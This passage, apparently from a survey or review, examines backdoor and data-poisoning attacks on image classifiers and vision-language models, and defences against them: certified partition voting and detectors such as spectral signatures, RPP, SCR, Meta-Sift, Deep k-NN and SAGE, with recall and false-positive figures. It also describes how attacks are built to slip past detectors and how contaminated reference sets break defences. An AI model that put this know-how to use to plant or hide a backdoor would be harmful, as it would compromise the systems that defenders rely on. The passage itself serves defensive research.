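| 128 | 95.0% | 0.1% |
| 384 | 98.3% | 0.5% |
| 1,281 | 99.5% | 67.4% |
| 3,843 | 99.8% | 80.9% |

The large square did slightly better with 32 poisons than the single pixel did with 1,281. Both columns use the same dataset and type of network, so the trigger alone changed the required number about fortyfold. A screen that leaves 100 poisons would stop the single-pixel attack completely but barely slow the large-square attack. The drawback for the attacker is that a square covering a sixteenth of the picture is easy to see.

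Diluting the poisons with clean images doesn't help much either. When Carlini and Terzis kept 300 poisons and varied the dataset from 50,000 to three million pairs, the backdoor stayed equally strong. With 75 poisons, it was just as strong up to a million pairs and then weakened, so near the threshold the poisons' share of the dataset matters somewhat, as well as their number. Model size matters too, because their smallest model, with a million parameters, never learned the backdoor, while one with 30 million learned it every time.

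More recent image experiments often poison the data used to fine-tune an already trained model that answers questions about images, and several report poisoning rates instead of counts. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) found that a rate of 0.1% planted no backdoor with any of three triggers, although 1% could. In *BackdoorVLM* (2025), image triggers that did poorly at 1% worked reliably at about 5%. These rates are far higher than the 0.01% that suffices for CLIP, so a screen would have more room for error with fine-tuning data.

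Once an attack has enough poisons, adding more barely raises its success rate. *Phantasia* (2026) reports a success rate of 73.1% with 1,000 poisons and 73.3% with 3,000 on one question-answering task. A screen that removed two thirds of those 3,000 poisons, a recall of 67%, would have barely lowered the success rate.

The recent attacks that need the fewest images use add-ons for image generators. In *Customization under Fire* (2026), attack success rose from under 30% with five training samples to nearly 100% with 15. But the attacker builds the whole add-on, so they don't have to hide the samples in a larger clean dataset.

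No small number of missed poisoned images is safe for every model. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves that a single poisoned example can plant a backdoor in some simple models, even if the attacker doesn't know the individual clean examples. This doesn't show that one image is enough for a large image classifier, where experiments point to dozens or more.

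### Outvoting the poisons

If a screen might miss poisoned images, the defender can train in a way that tolerates some of them. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training set into k separate parts and trains one network on each. The k networks then vote on each new image, and the class with the most votes wins.

A fixed rule assigns each picture to a part using only the picture itself. In their experiments, the rule adds up the pixel values and takes the remainder after division by k. Adding a poison therefore changes one part, one network and at most one vote. (The training also has to be exactly repeatable, so they sort the pictures and fix the random seeds. Otherwise, the networks trained on untouched parts might change by chance.)

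This gives a guarantee, called a certificate, for each test picture. Let n₁ be the number of votes for the winner and n₂ the number for its strongest rival, plus one if the rival would win a tie. The result can't change as long as the attacker has added or removed at most

⌊(n₁ − n₂)/2⌋

training pictures, where the brackets mean rounding down. Suppose 34 of 50 networks vote "bird", 12 vote "plane", and ties go to "bird". Each poison can at best turn one bird vote into a plane vote, which narrows the gap by two. After 11 poisons the vote stands at 23 to 23, and "bird" still wins. Altering an existing picture counts as two changes, one removal and one addition, because the altered picture may land in a different part.

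The certificate holds regardless of what the poisons look like. It also covers backdoors, provided the networks would have correctly classified the image containing the trigger if trained on unpoisoned data.

The drawback is lower accuracy, because each network trains on only a fraction of the data. On CIFAR-10 with 50 parts, accuracy on clean pictures was 70%, while the ordinary networks that Tran and colleagues trained on clean data reached about 93%. Half of the test pictures were classified correctly and guaranteed to stay so after any nine additions or removals of training images. With 250 parts, accuracy fell to 56% and the guarantee for half of the pictures fell to five changes, because weaker networks' votes are more divided and the winning margins shrink. On MNIST, which is far easier, 3,000 parts gave 93% accuracy and a guarantee against 509 changes for half of the pictures.

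The certificate is at most k/2, where k is the number of parts, and it reaches that value when all the networks agree. A guarantee against 250 residual poisons would therefore need at least 500 parts. Wang and Feizi show that this is far from practical on ImageNet. The last two columns give the attack success rate with the 16-by-16 square.

| Parts | Accuracy on clean pictures | Success, 32 poisons | Success, 128 poisons |
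|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 52.5% | 70.3% | 95.0% |
| 3 | 35.9% | 54.2% | 90.8% |
| 7 | 26.0% | 47.4% | 89.7% |
| 16 | 18.3% | 22.5% | 83.5% |

With the training set split into 16 parts, the guarantee covers at most eight poisons, but voting also weakened an attack with 32. The guarantee assumes that one poison is enough to corrupt a network, but it usually takes several, and here each network gets only about two. Wang and Feizi found that an attack weakens when the training set shrinks and the poisoning rate stays the same, which is further evidence that the number of poisons matters. The effect was larger for the single-pixel trigger. With 1,281 poisons, splitting the training set into seven parts cut the attack's success rate from 67.4% to 1.9%, but also halved accuracy on clean images.

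Accuracy falls less on coarser tasks. If an answer counts as correct whenever the right class is among the top 100 guesses out of 1,000, accuracy falls only from 97% to 83% with 16 parts. Narrower networks can handle the smaller parts, which reduces training time. Training all 16 took 2.9 hours on one graphics card, compared with 5.3 hours for the single large network, though classifying pictures took longer.

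Later methods get stronger guarantees from the same idea. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) adds a second round of voting between the two leading classes, so that networks that voted for neither still affect the result. With 32 networks for each of 50 parts, or 1,600 networks, this guaranteed the correct answer for 48% of CIFAR-10 test pictures after 20 additions or removals, compared with 20% for the previous best method.

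Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, still describe voting over parts as the state of the art among guaranteed defences against general poisoning, but they question whether so many parts are necessary. They calculate how many wrong labels each network can withstand, rather than assuming that one poisoned example is enough to change a network's vote. With this method, ten parts tolerated 219 wrong labels for half of the correctly classified CIFAR-10 test pictures, while 1,000 parts tolerated 173. In several comparisons, a single undivided model did better still. The results are exact only for infinitely wide networks. They also apply only to attackers who change labels but not pictures, so they don't yet help against a supplier who adds pictures with a trigger.

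A cleverer voting scheme may not improve the defence much. If the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is true, splitting and voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence when the networks learn from as few examples as possible. Progress would then have to come mostly from networks that need less data.

A defender can also screen first and vote afterwards, so that the certificate only has to cover the poisoned images the screen missed. This is simplest when the screen judges each image separately against a fixed reference set. If the score depends on the whole dataset, as the spectral score does, a poisoned image can also change which clean images the screen deletes, and each such change counts toward the number the certificate can tolerate. Either way, the defender still has to guess how many poisoned images the screen missed.

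## Backdoor images that sit among clean ones

A screen based on outlier scores works only if poisons score higher than most clean images. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash, 2020) tested the spectral score on poisons that did not meet this condition. These poisons looked like ordinary images of their class, had correct labels and showed no trigger. The attacker added the trigger only after training, to images given to the model.

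For each of ten pairs of ImageNet classes, Saha and colleagues added 100 poisoned images to 800 clean images of one class and trained a classifier to tell the two classes apart. On average, the classifiers correctly labeled 98% of untouched test images, but only 44% of images from the other class that had the trigger added. Classifiers trained on clean data correctly labeled 99% of those triggered images.

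The defender was told which class contained the poisons, which made the job easier. The screen then flagged the top 15% of that class, or 135 images. For eight of the ten pairs, all 135 were clean. For the other two, 55 and 8 were poisons.

Picking 135 of the 900 images at random would catch 15 poisons on average, and the chance of catching none is less than one in ten million. So for most pairs the score did worse than random picking, because the poisons scored as more typical of the class than many clean images. Poisons made up 11% of the class, slightly more than in the CIFAR-10 experiments where the same score worked, so rarity can't explain the failure. Saha and colleagues attribute it to a lack of separation between the poisons and the clean images. It may also matter that they trained only the last layer of a pretrained network, so the inner layers had never learned to respond to the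 trigger, whereas Tran and colleagues trained their whole network on the poisoned data.

Other researchers have since designed attacks to reduce the separation between poisoned and clean images that detectors rely on. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* points out that an attacker can violate any assumption a detector depends on.

The paper proposes detecting backdoors by the strength of a feature instead of by the separation between poisoned and clean images. Let g(k) be the model's average output on images with some feature when exactly k training images contain that feature. The feature's strength is g(k + 1) − g(k), the effect of one more example. The defender flags the images that contain the strongest feature. The paper argues that a natural feature stronger than the planted trigger would make a better trigger, so there is no reason to remove the planted one first. This is a sensible way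 to define the problem, but it won't satisfy a defender whose dataset contains a strong natural feature and a slightly weaker planted trigger that still works.

### The same detectors against ten attacks

Lin and colleagues compared their detector, RPP, with 12 others on CIFAR-10. They used ten attacks and made sure each succeeded more than 90% of the time, so weak backdoors don't explain the low recall of some detectors. The table shows recall, then the false positive rate, for six of the detectors. The last column averages all ten attacks.

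| Detector | Patch | Slight warping | Narcissus (clean-label) | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 93.1% / 5.6% | 59.6% / 8.8% | 12.1% / 8.5% | 65% / 8% |
| Activation clustering | 97.8% / 2.8% | 23.1% / 10.6% | 9.3% / 26.7% | 66% / 11% |
| STRIP | 98.5% / 10.3% | 13.3% / 29.9% | 0.0% / 0.8% | 57% / 17% |
| SCALE-UP | 100% / 19.3% | 84.2% / 19.9% | 67.3% / 19.5% | 79% / 21% |
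| TED | 100% / 2.9% | 92.6% / 8.8% | 91.7% / 10.5% | 91% / 10% |
| RPP | 98.5% / 5.9% | 93.7% / 6.5% | 96.1% / 19.6% | 95% / 9% |

All six detectors catch at least 93% of the patch poisons, so a test with only that attack would make them look about equally good. On Narcissus, recall ranges from 0% to 96%.

The spectral score flagged 12.1% of the Narcissus poisons and 8.5% of the clean images, so it did little better than random flagging. Activation clustering flagged 26.7% of the clean images and only 9.3% of the poisons, so deleting the flagged images would have raised the poisons' share of the dataset.

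SCALE-UP achieves much of its recall by flagging images too readily, including about a fifth of the clean images on average and 32% of them in one test. At a poisoning rate of 1%, its average recall and false positive rate give a precision of under 4%. MSPC, another detector in the comparison, had an average recall of 86% and a false positive rate of 19%. TED did better on both measures, so high recall doesn't require this many false alarms.

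### Testing how steady a prediction is

RPP relies on a trigger's robustness to noise rather than on an image's distance from others. If a little random noise on a picture changes the model's answer, the backdoor will often fail in practice, so a trigger has to be robust to be useful to an attacker. Lin and colleagues therefore expect the model's predictions to stay steadier under noise for poisons than for clean images.

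They first train a preliminary model on the suspect data. For each image x, they make J noisy copies by adding random values from a bell curve with standard deviation σ to the pixels. The score is

RPP(x) = (1/J) Σ max |p(x) − p(x + noise)|,

where p(x) is the list of probabilities that the model gives to the classes, and the maximum picks the class whose probability changes most. Lin and colleagues use three noisy copies. Suppose the largest changes are 0.35, 0.20 and 0.26 for a clean picture, and 0.01, 0.03 and 0.02 for a poison. Their scores are 0.27 and 0.02. Unlike an outlier score, a low value is suspicious here.

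The threshold comes from the scores of 100 verified clean images. With the usual setting, the screen flags any image that scores no higher than the sixth-lowest of these. A new clean image from the same distribution is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the combined ranking. Its chance of landing in the lowest six is 6/101, so the screen should flag about 6% of clean images on average. This argument, called conformal calibration, doesn't assume any particular shape for the score distribution.

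When Lin and colleagues checked this on clean images they had set aside, the false positive rate was between 4.0% and 5.5%. In the detection tests, it reached 19.6% on CIFAR-10 and about 31% on another dataset with very unequal class sizes. This is probably because the preliminary model was trained on the images it screens but not on the 100 verified ones. Models tend to be more confident about images they were trained on, so even clean ones can look suspiciously steady.

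### What the RPP certificate covers

Lin and colleagues call RPP the first certified detector of poisoned training images. Their certificate depends on the size of the trigger, ‖δ‖, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the white 3-by-3 square on a black MNIST background has a size of 3. They state that RPP is guaranteed to detect a poison if

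‖δ‖ ≥ σ(Φ⁻¹(p − ζ) − Φ⁻¹(q)).

Here p is the probability that the model gives to the attacker's class when the trigger is present, and q is an upper limit on the probability of that class for a noisy copy without the trigger. ζ is an upper limit on the poison's score, for which they use the detection threshold. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. With σ = 1, p = 0.99, ζ = 0.5 and q = 0.05, the minimum size is about 1.6, so the white square would qualify. (A second formula sets a maximum size, which is about 4.0 in this example.)

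The guarantee assumes that noise lowers the model's confidence in the attacker's class, which was true for at least 99.6% of the poisons in a check on CIFAR-10. It also assumes that the verified images are clean, that the attacker doesn't control training, that there is only one trigger and one target class, and that the preliminary model has learned the backdoor. The last condition affects recall, which on patch poisons was 88% when the preliminary model had trained for 20 passes through the data and 98.5% after 100 passes.

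The defender needs to know the trigger and the target class to calculate the minimum size. The certificate therefore describes which triggers RPP should catch, but it can't certify that a supplier's dataset is clean.

The published proof also seems to show the converse of what the certificate needs. It starts with a poison whose score is at most ζ and shows that its trigger must have at least the stated size. This implies that the screen misses poisons with smaller triggers, because they score above ζ, but not that it catches poisons with larger ones. In the tests meant to demonstrate the certificate, recall ranged from 84.5% to 100%, which is good evidence that the detector works but not that detection is guaranteed.

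### Unequal classes

RPP scores each image separately because Lin and colleagues wanted a screen that works on datasets with very unequal classes. In medical collections, for instance, healthy scans can outnumber cancer cases by more than a thousand to one. An attacker can label images from small classes as the largest class. The model is already biased towards that class, so the attack needs fewer poisoned images, and they make up a tiny share of the class.

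When the largest CIFAR-10 class was 200 times the size of the others, activation clustering caught less than 1% of the poisons in every attack. The best of the 12 rival detectors caught an average of 43% across the ten attacks. RPP averaged 59%, which would still leave about two fifths of the poisons in the data. On ten classes from iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs whose classes naturally differ in size, RPP caught between 75% and 87% of the poisons in six attacks and flagged between 11% and 24% of the clean images.

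Lin and colleagues also tested two attacks designed with knowledge of how RPP works. Class sizes affected recall more than either form of evasion. The first attack used fainter triggers, and 10% of the data had to be poisoned to keep it effective. RPP caught 99.7% of these poisons when the classes were equal in size, but only 46.5% at a class imbalance ratio of 200. The second attack was designed to make the model's predictions for the poisons less steady. RPP caught 90% of these poisons with equal classes and 60% at the highest ratio.

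### Subtracting the ordinary variation

SCR, the detector by Yang and colleagues, again uses distances between representations, but first removes the part of each representation that clean images of the same class can explain. This helps when poisoned images lie among clean ones, because an image can have an ordinary position overall and still differ from clean images in one small respect. The method has five steps.

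1. Take a network trained on the suspect data and compute the representation h of every image.
2. Rebuild each representation from 30 verified images of the same class. The rebuilt version is a weighted average, ĥ = Σ wⱼcⱼ, where the cⱼ are the representations of the verified images. The weights can't be negative and add up to one, and SCR chooses them to bring ĥ close to h.
3. Subtract to get the residual, r = h − ĥ, which is the part that the clean images can't explain.
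4. In each class, use a statistical model of the residuals to estimate whether many images share a shift in the same direction. Keep only the classes in which this shared shift is strong.
5. In those classes, score each image by how far its residual points along the shared shift. Flag the images that score above a threshold based on the verified images.

Suppose a representation has only two numbers and the first measures the size of a bird. The verified images are at (1, 0), (5, 0) and (9, 0), so the class average is (5, 0).

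| Image | Representation | Distance from class average | Residual | Score along (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large clean bird | (8, 0) | 3.0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Odd clean bird | (6, −1.5) | 1.8 | (0, −1.5) | −1.5 |
| Poison A | (3, 1) | 2.2 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Poison B | (7, 1) | 2.2 | (0, 1) | 1 |

A screen based on distance from the average would flag the large clean bird first. SCR can rebuild that bird exactly, as a quarter of (5, 0) plus three quarters of (9, 0), so its residual is zero. The odd bird has the longest residual, but no other image has a residual in the same direction. SCR looks for the pattern in the two poisons, which differ in size but have the same residual.

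Yang and colleagues replaced individual steps to see which ones mattered. When they subtracted the class average instead of a rebuilt version of each image, mean recall fell from 99.7% to 90.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 99.8% to 44.4% on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. When they scored images by the length of the residual and ignored its direction, recall was 70% on CIFAR-10 and 25% on Tiny ImageNet. Both results match the toy example, because subtracting the class average leaves ordinary variation in the residual, and unusual clean images can score as high as poisoned ones when direction is ignored.

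### Twelve attacks on three collections

Yang and colleagues tested SCR against twelve attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine of the same attacks on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. Poisons made up between 0.1% and 5% of the data. Mean recall exceeded 99.5% on every dataset, and the lowest recall in any test was 98.2%, for patch poisons on CIFAR-10. At a poisoning rate of 1%, that recall leaves nine of 500 poisons in the data.

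By contrast, each of the eight rival detectors caught fewer than 80% of the poisons in at least one attack on every collection. On CIFAR-10, poisons from a clean-label attack called BAAT overlapped with the clean images in the original representations. Three of the rivals caught almost none of them, while SCR caught all 500. SCR also caught at least 98.6% of the poisons from Adap-Blend, an attack built to defeat detectors that rely on separation between poisoned and clean images. However, Adap-Blend predates SCR, and its designers targeted other detectors.

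The rival detectors' scores are less certain than they appear in the tables. Lin and colleagues found that the confusion training detector caught 87% of the Adap-Blend poisons on CIFAR-10, while Yang and colleagues found that it caught none. The two teams may have used different poisoning rates or training settings.

SCR's false positive rate on CIFAR-10 averages about 2%. At that rate, with 1% of the images poisoned, a screen that catches every poison has a precision of 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.02 × 0.99), or about one third. In a dataset of 50,000 images, it would flag 500 poisons and 990 clean images, which would take about four hours to review at ten seconds each. Most of the other screens leave far more images to review.

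SCR also flagged no images when Yang and colleagues ran it on the three original, unpoisoned collections. The spectral score always deletes a fixed number of images, even when none are poisoned.

### Half a class of false alarms

The average false positive rate was 1.96% on CIFAR-10, 0.43% on CIFAR-100 and 0.23% on Tiny ImageNet. The rate falls as the number of classes grows mainly because each class makes up less of the dataset, rather than because SCR becomes more accurate. SCR removes images only from classes that pass the screen in step 4, and a single class makes up a tenth of CIFAR-10 but only one two-hundredth of Tiny ImageNet.

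The false positive rate is much higher inside the poisoned class. In the BAAT test on CIFAR-10, SCR flagged 2.44% of the clean images, or about 1,200. Only the attacked class passed the screen, so all of these came from that class and made up about 27% of its 4,500 clean images. If only the attacked class passed the screen in the other collections too, SCR flagged an average of roughly 40% of that class's clean images on CIFAR-100 and 45% on Tiny ImageNet. These figures are not far below the 47% to 63% that SCR flags without step 4.

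To find out how the deletions affected performance, they trained new networks on the remaining images. In one control run, they deleted the same number of images from each class at random. In another, they deleted only the poisons, which a real defender couldn't do. Target-class accuracy here means accuracy on clean test images from the attacked class.

| Collection | Attack success, random deletion | Attack success, SCR | Target-class accuracy, SCR | Target-class accuracy, only poisons deleted |
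|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.6% | 0.5% | 93.0% | 95.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.5% | 0.1% | 86.3% | 89.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 59.6% | 0.1% | 85.8% | 88.2% |

SCR stopped the attacks almost completely, and overall accuracy stayed within 0.4 percentage points of a network trained on the original clean data. Removing clean images by mistake lowered accuracy on the attacked class by two to four points compared with deleting only the poisons. An attacker might choose a class that matters, such as stop signs, so a defender should check the accuracy of that class separately and have people review its flagged images before deleting them.

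### What SCR takes for granted

SCR assumes that the attack has a single target class, and Yang and colleagues leave attacks with several targets for future work. If the class screen in step 4 misses the poisoned class, every poisoned image stays in the training set. SCAn, a rival method that also has to identify the poisoned class, failed to do so in seven of the twelve CIFAR-10 attacks. Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025) describe a related problem in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*. Tests that look for one class that stands out in a finished model can fail when a clean class is naturally extreme or when the backdoor is subtle. Their remedy, which resembles SCR's, is to suppress a class's ordinary features before measuring how unusual the class is.

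The experiments also didn't include very rare poisons. In every test, poisons made up at least about 9% of their class. A poisoning rate of 0.1% on CIFAR-100, for example, means 50 images in a class of 500. A shift shared by five images among 5,000 would be much harder to estimate, and these results don't show whether SCR would find it. The three collections also have classes of equal size, so the tests don't show how SCR performs under the kind of imbalance that hurt the detectors in the RPP comparison.

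SCR worked less well with very few verified images, and its recall levelled off at about 30 per class. That is 300 images for CIFAR-10 but 6,000 for Tiny ImageNet, or 6% of the whole dataset, and a dataset with 1,000 classes would need 30,000. The verified images also have to be clean, because a poisoned image among the 30 could help to reconstruct the other poisoned images and so shrink the residuals used to detect them.

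## Correctly labelled poisons: searching from a few confirmed examples

Yang and colleagues supply SCR with verified clean images but no confirmed poisons. Someone has to verify those images, which is hardest when a poison is correctly labelled and the attacker has changed its pixels only slightly. Anyone who checks images that carefully may also find a poison, and recent work suggests that even two confirmed poisons can help a great deal.

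### Poisons aimed at a single picture

Many of these poisons belong to targeted attacks, which aim to make a model misclassify one chosen picture. In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) needed only one poisoned image when the victim adapted a ready-made network, and about 50 when the victim trained the whole network. Even if the chosen picture were in a test set of 10,000, misclassifying it would lower accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points.

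A feature-collision poison gives a filter something to detect, because its representation lies near those of another class. Gradient matching, the attack in *Witches' Brew* (2020), produces poisons whose representations are distributed like those of clean images, so outlier filters do little better than chance.

Outlier scores can rank correctly labelled poisons as the most normal images in their class. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) poisoned a tenth of the dog images in CIFAR-10 and picked the 100 dog images with the lowest outlier scores. A random pick would be 90% clean. With the spectral score, the pick was 94% clean for Narcissus, a clean-label backdoor, and 87% clean for feature collision. With a score based on distance from a reconstructed "typical" dog, all 100 images picked in the Narcissus test were poisons.

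### What 48 annotators missed

Zeng and colleagues also tested whether people do better. They made 16 sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, each with 10% of its images poisoned by a different attack, and recruited 48 annotators from three data-labelling companies. Each annotator inspected one set, with three annotators per set. They looked at each image with its label and judged whether the image was clean.

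| What the attacker changed | Attacks tested | Poisons missed |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 1 | 8.3% |
| Pictures and labels | 10 | 10.8% |
| Pictures only | 5 | More than 86% |

The annotators were good at spotting wrong labels. When only the pictures had changed, they caught less than 14% of the poisons, and across the whole study they flagged about 9% of the clean images. On these poisons, they therefore did only slightly better than flagging images at random.

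CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels wide, so larger ones might be easier to judge. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) tested this with a newer attack on one collection of small pictures and two of larger ones. Twenty participants were told what triggers usually look like and asked to pick the one poisoned image out of five, but they did no better than chance.

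Given these results, deleting all flagged images would be safer than having a reviewer put back the ones that look fine, though it would discard more clean data. Suppose a screen flags 95 of 100 correctly labelled poisons. At a miss rate of 86%, the reviewer would return about 82 of those 95 to the training set.

### One bad image in the reference set

Poor inspection can also leave poisons in the reference sets that many defences depend on. If 1% of a dataset is poisoned, a random sample of 100 images contains at least one poison 63% of the time. If annotators catch 14% of the poisons and wrongly reject 9% of the clean images, 100 images that pass inspection still include at least one poison about 61% of the time.

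Zeng and colleagues measured the damage by slipping poisons into the reference sets of five defences.

| Defence | Poisons in the reference set | Result with a clean set | Result with the poisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector (finds poisons) | 1 of 100 | 99.95% caught | 3.11% caught |
| MNTD (finds backdoored models) | 10 of 1,000 | AUC 0.999 | AUC 0.628 |
| I-BAU (removes backdoors) | 8 of 1,000 | Attack success 12.6% | 81.8% |
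| Neural Cleanse (removes backdoors) | 30 of 1,000 | Attack success 18.8% | 62.7% |
| MW-Net (tolerates wrong labels) | 20 of 100 | Accuracy 91.2% | 81.8% |

They summarise this as a sharp decline with less than 1% contamination, which somewhat overstates the results in the table. Only the I-BAU test used less than 1%; two others used exactly 1%, and the last two used 3% and 20%. Still, a single image was enough to make the frequency detector useless.

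A much larger reference set doesn't necessarily help. *GARD* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) repairs backdoored CLIP models by training them further on 20,000 clean images. After the repair, the attack succeeded 0.8% of the time. Adding one poisoned image to the set raised this to 19%, and adding two raised it to 69%. The set had only 20 clean images for each of 1,000 classes, and the poisoned images carried the attacker's target label, so a single one made up nearly 5% of the images with that label.

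Some detectors are less sensitive to poisons in the reference set. The detector in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) had an AUC of 0.984 with a clean reference set and 0.931 when 5% of the set carried the same trigger as the poisons. Contaminating 1% of the set with a different trigger made no difference. Defenders can run this kind of test by planting a few poisons of their own in the reference set before they rely on it.

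### Sifting out a clean subset

Zeng and colleagues propose building the reference set automatically. Their method, Meta-Sift, relies on the idea that a model trained only on clean images makes large errors on poisoned ones. It therefore searches for a split of the dataset in which a model trained on one part makes the largest errors on the other. Because trying every split is impossible, the method gives each image a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights during training. It repeats this with several models and randomly altered copies of the images, then keeps the images with the highest average weight in each class.

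The 1,000 CIFAR-10 images that Meta-Sift selected contained no poisons in any of twelve attacks. In a separate test, the frequency detector caught 88.5% of patch poisons with a reference set chosen by Meta-Sift, 89.3% with a truly clean set and 44.9% with a random sample from the poisoned data.

Meta-Sift assumes that poisons are a minority in every class. It can reliably select about 5% of a dataset, which is enough for a reference set but too little to train a good model on. The defender still needs another method to find the poisons in the other 95%.

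### Deep k-NN: a vote among neighbours

*Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (Peri, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) introduced an early method for finding correctly labelled poisons. For each image, the defender finds the k images with the closest representations, and removes the image if its label isn't the most common one among them. If an attacker has moved a frog image's representation towards that of an aeroplane, most of its neighbours are aeroplanes, so the defender removes it even though its label, "frog", is correct.

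The poisons can also be neighbours of one another, and all of them are labelled "frog". If there are n poisons, k should be larger than 2n so that they can't form a majority of the neighbours. The defender doesn't know n, but Peri and colleagues found that a k of one to two times the number of images per class worked well.

In a test on 16 sets of 50 feature-collision poisons, Deep k-NN found 799 of the 800 poisons and removed 0.6% of the clean images. A plain outlier score, the distance from the class average, found 395 of the poisons. A second attack surrounds the target with five poisons. Deep k-NN found all 510 poisons in 102 sets of this attack, but it also removed 4.3% of the clean images, and only about a third of the images it removed were poisons.

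The method assumes that the neighbours' labels are right, which holds in a pure clean-label attack but may not for data from a careless or dishonest vendor. It also needs enough neighbours from the target's class. When that class was less than 70% as large as the others, the defence failed more often, until Peri and colleagues duplicated its images to make up the difference.

Their near-perfect recall was measured on sets of poisons that had already fooled an undefended model. In newer tests in *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026), Deep k-NN found an average of only 19 to 219 of 500 poisons, depending on the attack. Some of those attacks were weak, so their poisons may never have come close to the target. But recall was also low for attacks that succeeded almost every time.

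### Similarity to known poisons

According to *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024), retraining without the known manipulated images generally fails unless the defender has identified nearly all the manipulated ones. The paper raises the question of whether a defender could use a small confirmed sample to find the rest.

SAGE is an attempt to do that. Han and colleagues start with two verified clean images from each of CIFAR-10's ten classes and two confirmed poisons, just 22 images in total. Other defences they list assume between 100 and 10,000 verified clean images.

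A classifier trained on only 22 images would just memorise them, so Han and colleagues train a network on CIFAR-100, a separate collection of small images in 100 classes. Each round of training uses 800 images. A quarter serve as references with known labels, and the network predicts the labels of the rest from their similarity to the references. Predictions improve when images of the same class have similar representations, so training makes those representations more alike.

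The defender then applies the same rule to the suspect dataset without any further training, but with "poison" and "clean" in place of the class labels. The score of a suspect image x is

ĝ(x) = Σ exp(τ·sⱼ)·gⱼ / Σ exp(τ·sⱼ),

where both sums run over the verified images. The similarity sⱼ between x and verified image j is 1 if their representations point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. gⱼ is 1 for a confirmed poison and 0 for a clean image. The number τ, which the network learns during training, controls how much more the closest references count. The score is a weighted share of poisons among the references, and the defender removes every image that scores at least 0.5.

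Here is an example with three references and τ = 13.

| Reference | g | Similarity to image A | Weight for A | Similarity to image B | Weight for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed poison (a dog) | 1 | 0.80 | 32,860 | 0.65 | 4,675 |
| Clean dog | 0 | 0.70 | 8,955 | 0.80 | 32,860 |
| Clean aeroplane | 0 | 0.30 | 49 | 0.30 | 49 |

Image A scores 32,860 / (32,860 + 8,955 + 49), or 0.78, and the defender removes it. Image B scores 0.12 and stays. Image A is also fairly similar to the clean dog, and an outlier score might rank it as an ordinary member of its class. It scores high here because it is even more similar to a known poison.

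The result depends on τ. Han and colleagues report two learned values, about 13 and 3.5, for what appear to be the same settings. With τ = 3.5, image A would score only 0.53.

### 480 of 500 poisons

Han and colleagues tested three targeted attacks on CIFAR-10: feature collision, gradient matching and bullseye polytope, which surrounds the target with poisons. Each attack used 500 poisons, 1% of the dataset. They set three limits on how far the attacker could change a pixel and repeated every setting with 20 different datasets.

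The table gives their results for the middle limit, 16 steps on the usual 0-to-255 brightness scale. Each cell shows how many poisons a method found, how many images it removed in total, and the attack success rate after retraining.

| Attack (success without defence) | SAGE | Deep k-NN | Meta-Sift | EPIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision (25%) | 497 / 769 / 0% | 85 / 273 / 10% | 42 / 1,000 / 25% | 454 / 9,190 / 0% |
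| Bullseye polytope (100%) | 496 / 832 / 0% | 176 / 363 / 0% | 84 / 1,000 / 35% | 481 / 9,237 / 15% |
| Gradient matching (95%) | 480 / 897 / 5% | 39 / 225 / 10% | 51 / 1,000 / 40% | 60 / 20,174 / 5% |

Across all nine settings, SAGE found an average of at least 480 of the 500 poisons and removed between 769 and 995 images. Between 35% and 51% of the removed images were clean. The attack success rate afterwards was 0% or 5%, where 5% means one success in 20 trials.

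Meta-Sift is designed to pick a clean subset, but Han and colleagues reversed its ranking and deleted the 1,000 images it rated least likely to be clean. Used this way, it never found more than 105 poisons on average. This result doesn't measure how well it picks a clean subset.

EPIC, from *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022), drops images that are isolated from the others in how they affect training. It removed more than 9,000 images in every setting. Against gradient matching, it removed about 40% of the dataset but only about 12% of the poisons. Deleting the same number of images at random would have caught over three times as many poisons. The poisons were evidently less isolated than ordinary images.

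SAGE's calculated false positive rate is between 0.5% and 1%. Its precision is therefore 49% to 65% here, but would be only 1% to 2% if one image in 10,000 were poisoned. Scoring 50,000 images takes four minutes.

The attack success rates are harder to interpret than the counts. At the smallest pixel limit, gradient matching succeeded in 75% of trials without a defence. Deep k-NN found only 19 of the 500 poisons, yet the success rate fell to 10%. A few poisons may account for most of the attack's effect. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Delta-Influence*, found that removing a particular 19% of the gradient-matching poisons from CIFAR-10 stopped the attack, while removing the other 81% left it fully effective.

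But retraining may also have differed from the original training in some way that weakened the attack. Deep k-NN deleted only 205 images in that test, or 0.4% of the dataset, yet the retrained model's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 89.7%. Deleting so few images is unlikely to have caused that drop. A control run with random deletions would have settled whether retraining played a part, but Han and colleagues don't report one. SAGE's recall is therefore better evidence for the method than its attack success rates.

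### Weaker results elsewhere

On Tiny ImageNet, SAGE found only 126 of 250 bullseye-polytope poisons. It removed 187 images in total, and attack success fell from 30% to 10%. With 20 trials, that is a drop from six successes to two, which could be due to chance. With EPIC, attack success stayed at 30%, although the EPIC paper reports 0% for this kind of attack on the same dataset.

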